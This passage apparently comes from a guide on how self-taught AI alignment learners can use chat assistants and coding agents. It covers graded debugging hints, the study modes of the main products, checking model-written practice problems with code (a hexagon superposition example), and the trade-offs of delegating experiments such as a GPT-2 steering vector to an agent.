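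A learner can get hints in this form by pasting the function, its documentation and the test's output into a chat assistant and asking for one question at a time. Including a guess about the cause can lead to sycophancy, so it is better to leave it out.

Some faults aren't worth a student's time to track down. Kaieda found that two packages needed for an exercise set on sparse autoencoders (a method for separating the features that a model packs together) hadn't installed, although they were on ARENA's list of requirements. Finding that cause teaches nothing about autoencoders. Eubank suggests using models for tasks that are laborious, that the student could do unaided, and whose results are easy to check. Installing a package mostly meets these criteria. A fix for the softmax bug is easy to check, but a learner who has just met attention couldn't yet find it unaided.

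### Studying alongside an assistant

Kaieda found working through ARENA with Claude Code the most suitable way to study because it could answer questions that the notebooks' hints did not. Many of the experiments that came from those questions became material for planned articles, including one about a small model that keeps working after an attention head is removed.

Kaieda describes using an agent to ask more questions, the opposite of what many teachers fear. Kaieda doesn't say how much of the exercise code Claude Code wrote, and took no unaided test. Kaieda's company, Classmethod, resells Anthropic's products, and the article ends with an advertisement for that service. This is a reason to give the enthusiasm for Claude Code somewhat less weight, but probably not the frank description of being stuck on tensor shapes.

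The programmer Simon Willison's blog has a similar account from outside alignment. Matt Webb needed three-dimensional rotations for an app but had failed to learn quaternions, the mathematics usually used for them, from books and from mathematician friends. In August 2026 he described asking ChatGPT to teach him, having decided in advance not to ask it for the code. He learned just enough to make the app work.

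Some people deliberately make assistants inconvenient to use rather than rely on deciding each time. In *FAQs about LLMs, R, and this class*, written for a data visualisation course, Heiss (2026) says he opens Copilot and Claude only in the browser, turns autocomplete off in his editor, and treats generated code like a stranger's answer on a forum, usually rewriting it completely. A learner who worked this way on the softmax bug would have to choose what to paste, read the reply and type the change.

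Eubank agrees about autocomplete. He argues that even a suggestion the student rejects starts to shape how they think about the problem, because they have read it. But he prefers a chat panel inside the editor, hidden until he calls it up, because an assistant that can see the project gives better answers. For self-contained ARENA functions, a chat in the browser works almost as well. Once a project spreads over several files, a learner may paste the wrong one and get a confident diagnosis of a bug in code that works.

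Heiss goes further and argues that beginners shouldn't use these tools for coding at all, because people learn by struggling with errors, even when that means spending an hour looking for a missing comma. He bases this on his teaching experience, not on a trial. An hour spent looking for a comma teaches less about attention than an hour spent working out why the rows of an attention pattern sum to one, and graded hints can shorten the search for the comma without removing the more useful struggle. Heiss's students also have an instructor. Eubank tells students to go to teachers, teaching assistants, classmates and course materials before a model, but a solo ARENA learner has only the course materials.

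### Teaching settings in the main products

ChatGPT, Claude, Claude Code and Gemini all offer a setting whose instructions tell the model to teach instead of simply answering.

OpenAI released ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. It doesn't publish the mode's instructions, but Willison (2025) asked the model for them in several ways and got the same text each time, which suggests the text is real. The instructions tell the model to find out the user's goals and level, build on what they know, use questions and small steps, and check that they can restate an idea after a difficult part. They also forbid, in capital letters, doing the user's work for them. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports that if a student asks outright for the answer, ChatGPT replies that working it out is a better way to learn.

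In *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that relying on instructions would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and said it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. The instructions may well have changed since. The announcement also includes a student's three-hour session on sinusoidal positional encodings, a way of telling a transformer the order of its tokens. She came away understanding the topic well enough to feel confident, but OpenAI chose the testimonial, and her confidence doesn't show how well she would do on a test.

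Anthropic introduced Claude's learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to everyone that August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. The user picks "Learning" from a menu of styles, and Claude tries to lead them to a solution with questions. Northeastern University's *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study* describes a related template for study projects, with instructions the student can edit. An ARENA learner could add the graded sequence to those instructions.

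Google says much the same of Gemini's Guided Learning. *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* (Meares, 2025), an article on the company's blog, lists debugging code among its uses and says it will do homework with a student but not for them. The *Gemini Guided Learning System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of the instructions that Google has not confirmed, is more permissive. Gemini should guide first, but after two or three wrong attempts, signs of serious frustration or a direct request, it should give as much help as the user needs to continue, up to the full answer to that part of the problem. If the user makes no attempt and types something like "idk", it should give the answer to the current step and ask about the next one.

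A learner with the softmax bug could therefore get the fix by typing "idk" a few times. The rule is still defensible for someone studying alone, who might otherwise give up for the night. Under the same text, Gemini should also explain how the user could have caught a mistake when it corrects one. For the softmax bug, it would mention the row-sum check even after giving away the answer. Most people asking for a quick fix would not otherwise hear about that check.

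Claude Code's Learning style works differently because the agent can edit files. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Output styles*, Claude does the routine work, explains its choices, and leaves a few lines for the user wherever there is a real design decision. It marks the place with a TODO(human) comment, explains what to write and what to consider, and waits. When the user has finished, it comments on their code and continues. In the blog post *Claude Code's Output Styles*, the developer johnoct (2025) recommends the style after becoming good at prompting and feeling their own problem-solving slip.

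The division makes sense for a professional building an application, but it suits ARENA less well. The axis of a softmax has one correct value, so it is not a design decision, and Claude may write it correctly itself. The learner could then finish an attention exercise having written only a few less important lines. Claude Code also accepts custom styles, which are short text files, and a learner could write one telling Claude to leave every exercise function to them and to give help in the order described above.

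### How well the settings hold up

All of these settings are easy to leave. Students can turn study mode on or off mid-conversation, and a single command changes Claude Code's style. *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* (Furze, 2025), written by an educator, notes that nothing stops a frustrated or bored student from going back to ordinary ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features* makes the same point about learning mode. This matters less for adults studying alignment in the evenings, who have no grade to cheat for, but they may still switch when they are tired.

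Anthropic's documentation says that output styles are instructions that nothing enforces. For anything that must always happen, it recommends a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points. A learner could use one to block edits to the exercise files. They could still remove the hook, but that takes more thought than typing a request.

In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) tested the three chat settings by hand in dozens of conversations, on topics from quadratic equations to black holes. ChatGPT still gave away answers with little prompting. When the user was confused, Claude and Gemini kept rephrasing the explanation without trying to find the cause. All three spent almost no time finding out what the user already knew and relied heavily on multiple-choice questions.

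For debugging, the most serious of these faults is failing to look for the source of the confusion. A learner who can't see why the rows of an attention matrix should sum to one may have mixed up queries and keys. If so, asking what a row stands for would help, but explaining softmax more clearly won't.

The tests were informal, and the models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) have since been replaced. Perczel and Chow also work for Polygence, which sells human tutoring and was training its own teaching model. But they had relevant experience from 2024, when the company built a tutor by writing instructions for GPT-4 and 71 students used it. GPT-4 did not reliably follow even simple instructions, such as to vary the number of questions or avoid long replies, and the company gave up on the approach in early 2025. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

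Independent trials by teachers offer even less evidence. When Furze asked study mode about the word "synecdoche", it gave him a series of questions and then a quiz without waiting for him to reply. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* found it more helpful when questions were more specific, particularly in mathematics. A pasted function with a failed test is a very specific question, so study mode may be most helpful for debugging.

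Stronger evidence comes from a vendor report, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), which describes a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Some used ChatGPT's study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes, and the others used Google Search and YouTube with AI summaries turned off. Study mode raised microeconomics scores by roughly 15 per cent but made no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into study time. Since no group used ordinary ChatGPT, we can't tell from the study whether study mode's teaching instructions helped or whether any chat assistant would have done as well.

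OpenAI used the results to argue that exam scores miss much of what matters, and announced its own measures. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* calls it suspicious for a company to invent a new measure to show that its product works. This criticism doesn't apply to the microeconomics gain, which was measured by an exam, but it is a good reason to wait for outside research before trusting results on the new measures.

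*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, 2026), a report from Google and its partner Fab AI, describes a larger trial of Guided Learning, which enrolled 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Guided Learning in about half of their lessons and the rest had ordinary lessons. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests. Pupils with Guided Learning gained 0.258 SD more (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of trials, the analysis included only 1,423 pupils, about four-fifths of those enrolled.

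Only 2.1 per cent of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution, and 76.4 per cent asked a guiding question. But only 5 per cent of the conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer, so the trial gives little evidence of how Gemini responds when someone insists on one. The pupils also had lessons planned by teachers, a partner to share a device with, and a class discussion afterwards, all of which a solo learner lacks. The control classes again had no ordinary chatbot, so the trial doesn't compare Gemini with one.

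Franco and colleagues did make this comparison, but they tested guidance for students instead of a product setting. In their study of 572 students learning Esperanto, which appears in the same review, ChatGPT with brief advice on using it to learn raised unaided scores by 0.86 SD, compared with 0.09 SD for ChatGPT alone. For an ARENA learner, a short written rule about when to ask for the fix may help as much as the product setting.

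### Assistants that withhold solutions

Some universities have built programming assistants that are designed not to give students the answer. CodeAid, developed at the University of Toronto, answers conceptual questions, marks up a student's faulty code with suggestions, and writes pseudocode (a plain-language outline of a program) instead of working code. Its developers ran it in a programming class of about 700 students and studied several thousand uses. Harvard's introductory computer science course, CS50, offers a chat assistant that is meant to lead students towards an answer without giving it to them. The assistant takes the form of a rubber duck, after the practice of debugging by explaining one's code aloud to a toy.

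In both cases the teachers write the rules and students can't edit them. Students can still open ordinary ChatGPT in another tab, so the restriction works mainly by making the restricted tool more convenient. Neither rollout had a randomised comparison group, so they show that large classes will use such an assistant, and how, but not whether students debug better without it.

*RelianceScope* (2026), a study of how students depend on chatbots, shows how readily a model gives students code unless instructed not to. Students spent 20 minutes learning Vue.js, a tool for building web pages, with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that had access to their code, their current step and the answer code. The researchers kept restrictions to a minimum to observe natural use, but they still had to instruct the model not to give the answer code at once, because otherwise a student who asked for a hint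 might get the solution. The students took the same ten multiple-choice questions before and after, which didn't test whether they could find a bug alone.

A coding agent with access to ARENA's solutions is in much the same position as that chatbot. A learner who wants hints from it should say so before pasting the first error, tell it not to open the solution files, and say which step it should stop at.

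## Using a model to write practice problems and check answers

A learner who has fixed the softmax bug won't get much more practice from repeating the exercise, because they remember the answer. ARENA has a limited number of exercises, and most papers come with none. A language model can write a new problem in seconds, with an answer to compare against. The problem or the answer may be wrong, so the learner needs a way to check both.

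### What learners ask for

Some learners ask for a variant of an exercise they have finished, such as an attention function that must ignore padding (filler tokens that make short texts as long as the others). Others ask for a quiz on a paper, or a mock interview in which the model asks them to write part of a transformer and explain each line as they go.

Flashcards suit definitions and formulas. Anki, a flashcard program, shows each card again after longer and longer gaps, a method called spaced repetition. *How To Use AI for the Ancient Art of Close Reading* (2026), a guide on the fast.ai website, recommends making cards while reading with a model. The fastanki library lets readers add them to their usual deck without leaving the conversation.

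A few people ask a model for a whole tutorial. *Claude the Instructor* (2026) is a first-person account of learning dbt, a tool for organising data processing, by moving an existing project to it. The learner told Claude Code to teach dbt through the move instead of simply translating the code, and put this instruction and a record of progress in a file that the agent reads each time it starts.

*Lathe* (devenjarvis, 2026), released in June 2026, turns this into a tool. The user types a request such as "build a 3D slicer in Erlang", and a coding agent writes a tutorial in several parts, with exercises, sources and side-notes that prompt the reader to think. The user reads it in the browser and types all the code by hand. A second model can check that the code compiles and runs, though the softmax bug would pass that check. The developer finds that typing makes odd passages easier to notice,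 but offers no test of this, and tells people to read a human-written tutorial first if there is one. In alignment, that means using ARENA for the standard topics and Lathe for recent papers that nobody has turned into exercises.

All these requests, apart from reading a tutorial, make the learner produce an answer. Recalling something from memory, which psychologists call retrieval practice, makes it easier to recall later and works better than rereading. It also helps students find the gaps in their knowledge, according to An, Acharya and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions*. Feedback after the attempt strengthens the effect and corrects mistakes, according to research cited by Dang and Nguyen (2026) in *Verified, not generated*. They also point out that students can simply read the model answers in a study guide, which is only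 rereading.

### From a skill to a marked answer

The learner starts by naming one narrow skill. "Superposition" is too broad, while "work out how much evenly spaced features interfere with each other" is about right. Jacobs, Jaschke and colleagues (2025), in *Unlimited Practice Opportunities*, had a system write 200 Python tasks and asked experts to rate them. When asked for one programming concept, the system covered it in 94 per cent of the tasks, but when asked for three, it covered them all in only 40 per cent.

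The learner then asks for the problem without its answer and has a new chat write the answer key from the problem alone. If the key relies on an assumption the problem doesn't state, the problem is probably incomplete. Witsken, Crk and Gultepe (2025), in *LLMs in the Classroom*, give an example from an operating systems course. ChatGPT wrote a question about how many disk operations it takes to find a file's inode, the record of where its data is stored. The question looked fine, but it didn't state whether the top-level folder's inode was already in memory, so several answers were defensible, and some weren't among the options. The instructor discovered this only by working out the solution.

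The next step is to run the code. In Jacobs and colleagues' system, a program ran each model-written solution against the model-written tests and sent any errors back for another try, up to five times. This raised the share of tasks that worked from 75.5 to 89.5 per cent. But a solution can pass its tests even when both fail to match the problem. Of the 185 tasks that experts considered solvable, only 80 per cent had correct tests. The most common fault was a test that expected the wrong value.

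Tests can also be too easy to pass. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that one of the dummy functions submitted to a published set of programming problems passed. A learner can check generated tests the same way, by running them on a function that returns zeros.

A learner who runs the check will see the answer. An assistant that can run code can run the check instead and report only whether the answer key passes. Otherwise, the learner can attempt the problem before running the check.

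The learner attempts the problem with the assistant closed. In the Esperanto trial described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions than students who could only browse the web. Neither ChatGPT group did better on the unaided exam, with effects of 0.04 SD for ordinary access and −0.12 SD for written guidance. The 0.86 SD gain cited earlier for the guided students therefore does not apply to that exam.

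Only after the attempt does the learner ask for marking, giving the model the checked key and their own working.

### From a pentagon to a hexagon

Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. ARENA teaches it with a toy model that has to store five features in two numbers. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, and the best arrangement spaces the five directions 72° apart, toward the corners of a regular pentagon.

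The overlap between two directions of length one is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours in the pentagon overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and features two corners apart by cos 144° = −0.809. To read the features back, the model computes

output = ReLU(WᵀWx)

where x lists the feature values, the columns of W are the five directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. (The full toy model also adds a constant to each output.) If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the output is (1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309). The 0.309s are interference, and the squared error is 2 × 0.309² = 0.19.

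A learner who has done this exercise asks for a variant with six features. The problem places six directions of length one evenly around a circle, activates the first feature with a value of 1, and asks for the output. Suppose the answer key gives (1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0, 0.309). It has the right number of entries, and the 0.309 looks familiar, so the learner may well accept it. A few lines of code are enough to catch the mistake:

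```python
import torch as t

n = 6
angles = 2 * t.pi * t.arange(n) / n
W = t.stack([t.cos(angles), t.sin(angles)])  # 2 rows, n columns
print((W.T @ W)[0])
```

This prints 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. The neighbours are now 60° apart and overlap by cos 60° = 0.5, so the correct output is (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). The answer key is wrong because it still uses the pentagon's angle. The exercise is meant to show that the squared error rises to 0.5, more than two and a half times its previous value.

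Setting n to 5 first checks the code itself, because the second number should then be 0.309. It also helps that the code computes the angle from n. If the model had written the check in the same chat where it made the mistake, with 72° typed in, the answer key and the check would have agreed.

The code doesn't check whether the question makes sense. If the question had been about "the overlap between two features in the hexagon", 0.5, −0.5 and −1 would all be correct, depending on the pair. Printing the whole row at least makes this ambiguity visible.

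Suppose the learner answers (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5). The overlaps are right, but the learner has forgotten the ReLU. Comparing this answer with the key shows only that it is wrong. A model given the key and the learner's working can point out the missing step.

### How often generated questions are faulty

An and colleagues wanted five multiple-choice questions for every 10 to 15 minutes of their data science lectures. They usually had to ask for at least 15, because about two-thirds weren't good enough. One question asked for a slice of a three-by-three table, and none of the four options was correct. Another gave away its answer by asking which engine the section "What is Spark?" described. A third asked for the cost function for logistic regression and offered both log likelihood and cross-entropy as options, though either is defensible. The models were free versions from early 2025,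 including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Automatic filtering improves the quality of model-written exercises. Campus AI, a company whose app writes exercises from students' own documents, uses a panel of models to check the exercises and rejects about 36 per cent. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues at the company report that teachers rated 446 exercises that passed the filter, judging 86.5 per cent good and 2.2 per cent factually incorrect. Most of the others were confusing or had more than one valid answer. The teachers also wanted more emphasis on concepts and less on specific details. A solo learner without such a filter will probably get worse exercises, though a current model may do better than these systems did.

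Evidence is mixed on how the difficulty of model-written questions compares with that of human-written ones. Witsken and colleagues randomly gave 25 students either the instructor's question or a model-written one on the same topic. The instructor had approved every model-written question used, but for five topics ChatGPT never produced an acceptable one. Most other comparisons come from medical education, including *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, with 24 junior doctors, and *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*. *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* made a similar comparison.

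| Comparison | Average score, model-written | Average score, human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Witsken and colleagues, operating systems | 74% | 83% |
| *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* | 78% | 69% |
| *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* | 70% | 64% |
| *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* | 79% | 81% |

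Students in operating systems found the model's questions harder, perhaps because they were used to their instructor's style. The junior doctors found them easier, as did participants in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*. The other two differences in difficulty are small.

How well a question separates strong students from weak ones matters more than its average difficulty. Examiners measure this with a discrimination index, which is positive when stronger students do better on the question. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, a study of 159 medical students, 56 per cent of the model's questions fell below the usual minimum of 0.20, compared with 26 per cent of the human ones. Three of the model's questions had a negative index, so weaker students did better on them, which can happen when the answer key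 is wrong. Several other studies found no significant difference, and the systematic review *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* rated the evidence on discrimination as very low certainty.

A learner studying alone can't compute a discrimination index, but can notice when a question can be answered without understanding the topic. Many faulty multiple-choice questions give the answer away because the correct option is much longer than the others. Questions answered with a number, a short explanation or working code avoid this problem because they have no options to compare.

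### Scores after practising on them

Students in An and colleagues' courses averaged 89 per cent on a quiz after a week with generated questions, and 73 per cent after a week without any. The two quizzes covered different material, and only 31 and 27 students took them. No group practised on human-written questions, so the study only supports having practice questions over having none. An instructor had also sorted the generated questions before students used them.

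Beauchesne and colleagues estimated how many attempts students needed before they had an 80 per cent chance of answering correctly. The median was 7.22 with Campus AI's exercises, and an earlier study of expert-designed material reported 6.54. The two studies covered different students and subjects, however. The generated exercises were used both to teach and to measure learning, so if they were too easy, students would seem to learn faster than they did.

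The best evidence comes from *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 2,383 adults, most of them students aged 18 to 23. They took half of a practice GRE, the American graduate school admission exam, then spent an hour with a model, a human tutor or unrelated videos. The model planned the lesson from each participant's mistakes, wrote the practice problems and answer keys, and discussed them in a chat. Everyone then took a second test on their own, with questions that neither the models nor the tutors had seen.

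People taught by a model gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or about two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did 0.58 points better than models, a difference small enough to count as equivalent by the study's criterion. The equivalence held for the quantitative section on its own but not for the verbal one.

The gain came even though some answer keys were doubtful. Students could flag answers they thought were wrong, and they did so for about 11 per cent of the quantitative problems they answered with GPT-5.4 mini, the model with the highest rate. Some of those flags probably came from the students' own mistakes.

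The trial had no group that worked through practice problems alone, so it is unclear how much the conversation added. It also had no delayed test. Handshake AI both ran and funded the trial. For an ARENA learner, the trial shows that an hour on imperfect generated problems can still teach something, at least in school-level mathematics.

### Models as markers

Studies of models marking code have had discouraging results, though they used older or smaller models. *Open, Small, Rigmarole* (2025) tested the feedback that Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, gave on students' faulty programs. The feedback nearly always pointed to a particular place in the code, but none of it was completely correct, and on one of the two tasks a third of it was entirely wrong. *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) found that more than 45 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's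 comments on failing programs raised issues unrelated to the failed tests. Such comments may lead a beginner to spend time on other changes while the bug remains.

Current models are much better at programming, so these error rates are probably too high for them. Even so, a learner has no reason to ask a model whether a function is correct when a sound test can settle it. The model's comments are more useful once the test has failed, or when the answer is an explanation and there is no test to run. The model may be sycophantic about explanations, so the learner can use the same methods for getting criticism that were described for papers.

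It helps to ask the model for something more specific than a grade, such as the first line where the learner's work departs from the checked answer key. The learner can then judge whether the model is right about that line.

### What ARENA's exercises have that generated ones lack

McDougall bases his ARENA exercises on his own replication of a published result. He does most of that work over one intense weekend, and whenever something confuses him, he works it out and writes himself an explanation. He uses those notes as the text between exercises. To decide how to split the work, he asks which ideas he needed for each piece of code.

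For the set on superposition, he started with a notebook from Anthropic that calculated each feature's dimensionality inside a plotting function. Dimensionality is the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, Ŵᵢ is that direction scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so each feature gets 0.4 of a dimension. In the hexagon, the sum is 3, so each feature gets a third. McDougall thought the idea was worth understanding, so he took the calculation out of the plotting code and made it an exercise. A learner who asks a model for practice with overlaps probably won't get this exercise, because they haven't yet heard of dimensionality.

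He also looks for topics that are under active research, teach both theory and coding, and don't need much computing power. He left out causal tracing, a technique for locating where a model stores a fact, partly because the area had become less active. He also thought students would find it unsatisfying, since it mainly requires carefully following an exact procedure and contains few new ideas.

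A learner usually generates an exercise by typing a sentence into a chat. Nobody has done the replication, so the hints are guesses about where people get stuck, and no other learners have reported bugs. The exercise also tends to stop at a correct answer, whereas McDougall wants each section to end with a satisfying result. The learner can fix some of this by giving the model a paper and its code and asking for an exercise that ends by reproducing one of the plots. The hexagon problem could end with training the toy model on six features and plotting the directions it learns, which may not form a hexagon.

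McDougall used ChatGPT often while writing the exercises, mainly to improve the structure of his functions and to write simple helper code that he wasn't going to set as an exercise.

### Skycak's argument about who benefits

Justin Skycak works on Math Academy, an adaptive online math course. His *How I Would Go About Learning an Arbitrary Subject* describes three sessions of learning biology with GPT-4o. He had given the model a long document on effective teaching. In the first session he answered 18 questions in under half an hour, but spent about ten minutes correcting the tutor. The tutor asked for essays when he needed narrow questions, tested him on things it hadn't explained, and used true-or-false questions that required little recall.

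The second session was worse. GPT-4o tried to review a topic it had never tested him on, and he spent most of the time on corrections. For the third session, he put all his earlier complaints into the opening prompt, and the sessions settled into a workable routine. He still had to object to questions he could answer by copying the sentence above them.

Skycak concludes that prompting can slightly speed up learning for people who could already teach themselves from textbooks and only lack time. He considers this group tiny and thinks everyone else needs a full learning system that chooses the material and keeps them on track. His own sessions worked because he is an expert on learning and could spot and correct each fault as it occurred. He thinks small faults would otherwise accumulate until the lessons stopped working. Dang and Nguyen make a related argument about the "judgement burden",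 the expertise needed to tell good output from bad. The weakest students have the least of this expertise, so unchecked material should help them least.

Skycak has a commercial interest in learning systems, and he took no test. The best evidence against his view is StudentBench, where ordinary students with no expertise in teaching gained about as much from models as from human tutors, even though the models had only two short prompts and little supporting software. Skycak also concedes that his makeshift tutor was more efficient than any other biology resource he had found. Most alignment topics have no adaptive system either, so the realistic alternative to a model is a paper or a notebook.

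StudentBench doesn't test Skycak's claims about long-term study, because its sessions lasted an hour and the researchers supplied the test, the timetable and the payment. Skycak also warns that poor teaching can be enough to refresh old knowledge, and that the real test is teaching new material. Much of the GRE's mathematics is school material that participants had already seen, while a learner starting on superposition is usually new to the subject.

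People teaching themselves alignment are also more likely than most to belong to Skycak's small group, since many of them already learn from papers and notebooks. They can avoid much of the problem he describes by following ARENA's order of topics and asking the model only for extra problems on the skill they have just practised. A bad problem then wastes a few minutes, whereas a beginner may not find out until much later that a model has planned months of study badly.

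## Letting a coding agent write the code

A research project has no answer key, unlike an ARENA exercise, and a learner with a job may have only a weekend for it. The learner can save a lot of typing by describing an experiment to a coding agent, which writes the program, runs it and plots the result.

### What the learner hands over

Nanda's happiness steering vector is a typical small project. The learner asks the agent to compute the average difference between happy and sad prompts at the middle layer of GPT-2 Small (an old model that interpretability researchers often practise on) and to chart whether adding that difference makes the model's text more cheerful. The agent works until it has produced the chart, and the learner looks at it and decides what to try next.

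Agents can also run less routine experiments. In *you and your research agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes an agent that looked for the neurons behind GPT-2's ability to recite the digits of pi, then wrote up the analysis. Goodfire found that agents do far better at experiments when they can use a live notebook. A notebook also lets the learner see the intermediate results.

| Part of the project | Does the learner still practise it? |
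|---|---|
| Choosing the question and predicting the answer | Yes |
| Designing the comparison | Partly, since the agent fills in whatever the request leaves out |
| Writing tensor code and learning the library | No |
| Finding bugs | Only bugs that the agent misses and the learner notices |
| Reading code | Only if the learner chooses to |
| Interpreting the chart and planning the next experiment | Yes |
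| Writing up the project | Yes, unless the learner delegates that too |

The second row is easy to overlook. The request above doesn't specify which tokens to average over or how strongly to add the vector, so the agent has to decide, probably without asking. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions, agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3 per cent of turns.

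Some learners deliberately test how much coding they can delegate while still understanding the results. In *On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability*, a blogger pairs each reading with an ARENA exercise on the same idea and has Claude Code write most of the project's code.

### The case for delegating

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes the strongest case for delegation. Its *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises people with about 30 hours for a project to use models for all of their coding. It accepts that writing everything by hand and understanding each line is sometimes appropriate, but not during a sprint.

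BlueDot's first reason is that 30 hours isn't long enough to learn both engineering and research. The skill to build is research taste, the ability to choose experiments, form hypotheses worth testing, and adjust one's intuitions when a result is surprising. Taste develops through many rounds of experiment. Suppose reading and writing take ten of the 30 hours. The learner can then run five experiments at four hours each, or 20 at one hour each.

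The second reason is that faster coding leaves time for follow-up questions and for writing. Sharing a project brings feedback and new opportunities, and BlueDot doubts that hand-written code will impress anyone. The third is that directing agents is a skill worth practising, because the most productive safety researchers already work this way. The first two reasons assume that agents save time, which controlled trials with software developers haven't always confirmed.

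John Hughes and Ethan Perez, who wrote the guide *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* for people doing alignment experiments, consider code assistants essential in their projects. MIT's *Agentic Coding* course page teaches students to write reusable prompts, run several agents in parallel, and build some applications without writing any code themselves.

In a guide to coding agents for machine learning research, Wei notes that people have long managed code they didn't write. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, mostly merges other people's changes. But Wei concludes that software engineering is becoming more important, since agents will make every codebase more complex. Torvalds can judge other people's code because he knows how an operating system should work, but a beginner doesn't yet know transformers that well.

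Figures on how much code agents write at AI companies are mostly self-reported. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, says that autonomous agents create 35 per cent of the pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that it merges internally, a figure quoted in the teaching notes *AI Tutorial* (2026). Cursor sells these agents, and the share of pull requests doesn't measure how much code the agents wrote or how much human direction they needed. In SWE-chat's data from outside the companies, agents wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that users committed (saved to the project's history) in 41 per cent of cases. All of these users had already chosen to use an agent.

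*Hedwig* (2026) includes a survey of 21 regular users of coding agents, all but one with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code. Alignment beginners who delegate from the start have not developed that understanding in the first place.

### The case for writing code by hand first

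The main argument against delegating early is that a learner who can't read an implementation can't tell whether it tests the intended hypothesis, as can happen with the steering vector.

Nanda warns people doing this exercise to leave out the first token of each prompt when they collect activity, because its activity vector is often unusually long. Suppose the agent averages over every token instead, and each prompt begins with the same start-of-text marker. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activity at that marker is identical in every prompt. Say that vector has length 3,000, the happy prompts are 10 tokens long and the sad ones 12. The first token contributes

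3,000 / 10 − 3,000 / 12 = 300 − 250 = 50

to the difference between the two averages. If the real difference in mood has length 5, the "happiness vector" mostly records that the sad prompts were two tokens longer.

The script still runs and the vector has the right shape. Adding it may garble the text or fail to make it happier, and the learner may conclude that GPT-2 has no direction for happiness. BlueDot wants learners to adjust their intuitions after surprising results, but here they would be learning from a bug. The same code would work if all the prompts had the same length, because the first token would cancel out.

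Someone who writes the averaging step by hand has to decide which tokens to include. They might decide wrongly, but they know the choice exists and can question it when the result looks odd.

### Nanda's advice

Nanda's guide gives different rules for study and research. For ARENA and similar exercises, he tells people to use only a chat assistant in the browser, to use it only as a tutor, and never to copy and paste its code. In research, he thinks it is a mistake not to make models a core part of writing code. The researchers he mentors had improved strikingly within six months, and he attributes a good part of that to better models.

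Even in research he wants people to read the code. In September 2025 he called Claude Code tempting but bad for learning and iteration, and kept it for throwaway work and first drafts. If a draft has many bugs, he suggests reading it oneself or starting again. He preferred Cursor because it made the model's code easier to read. Both products have changed since, but a learner can still judge any tool by how easy it makes reading the code.

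He makes two exceptions to using models freely in research. Someone learning a new library should first try to write the code themselves and turn to a model when stuck. A later randomised trial of software developers examined this situation. Anyone about to write up results that rest on mostly agent-written experiments should rewrite the key ones by hand, in case the model introduced a silly bug.

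His standard for coding by hand is modest. A beginner should understand core techniques such as activation patching well enough to code them on GPT-2 Small, but they can use plenty of help from models and documentation. He cares most about whether they can correctly explain the technique to a friend or a model.

Nanda and BlueDot disagree about what a beginner should practise. BlueDot wants a sprint to train only research taste. Nanda puts the skills with the quickest feedback first, and so tells beginners to mostly ignore taste and start with writing and debugging experiments. The disagreement is partly about terms, since BlueDot counts learning from a surprising result as taste, while Nanda lists interpreting a single experiment among the skills with quick feedback. A learner who has written a transformer and a few patching experiments by hand, and then delegates coding to an agent during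 a sprint, would be following most of both pieces of advice. The two conflict more for someone whose first project is the sprint.

### Asking the model until confident

BlueDot anticipates the objection that learners need to know whether their code implements the experiment they intended. Its suggestion is to have the same model summarise the code and "keep asking it questions until you are confident".

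An accurate summary of the faulty steering vector code would be that it averages activity over all tokens in each prompt and subtracts the sad average from the happy one. A learner who doesn't know about the problem with the first token will see nothing wrong with this and, as with patching in the reverse direction, won't know to ask about it.

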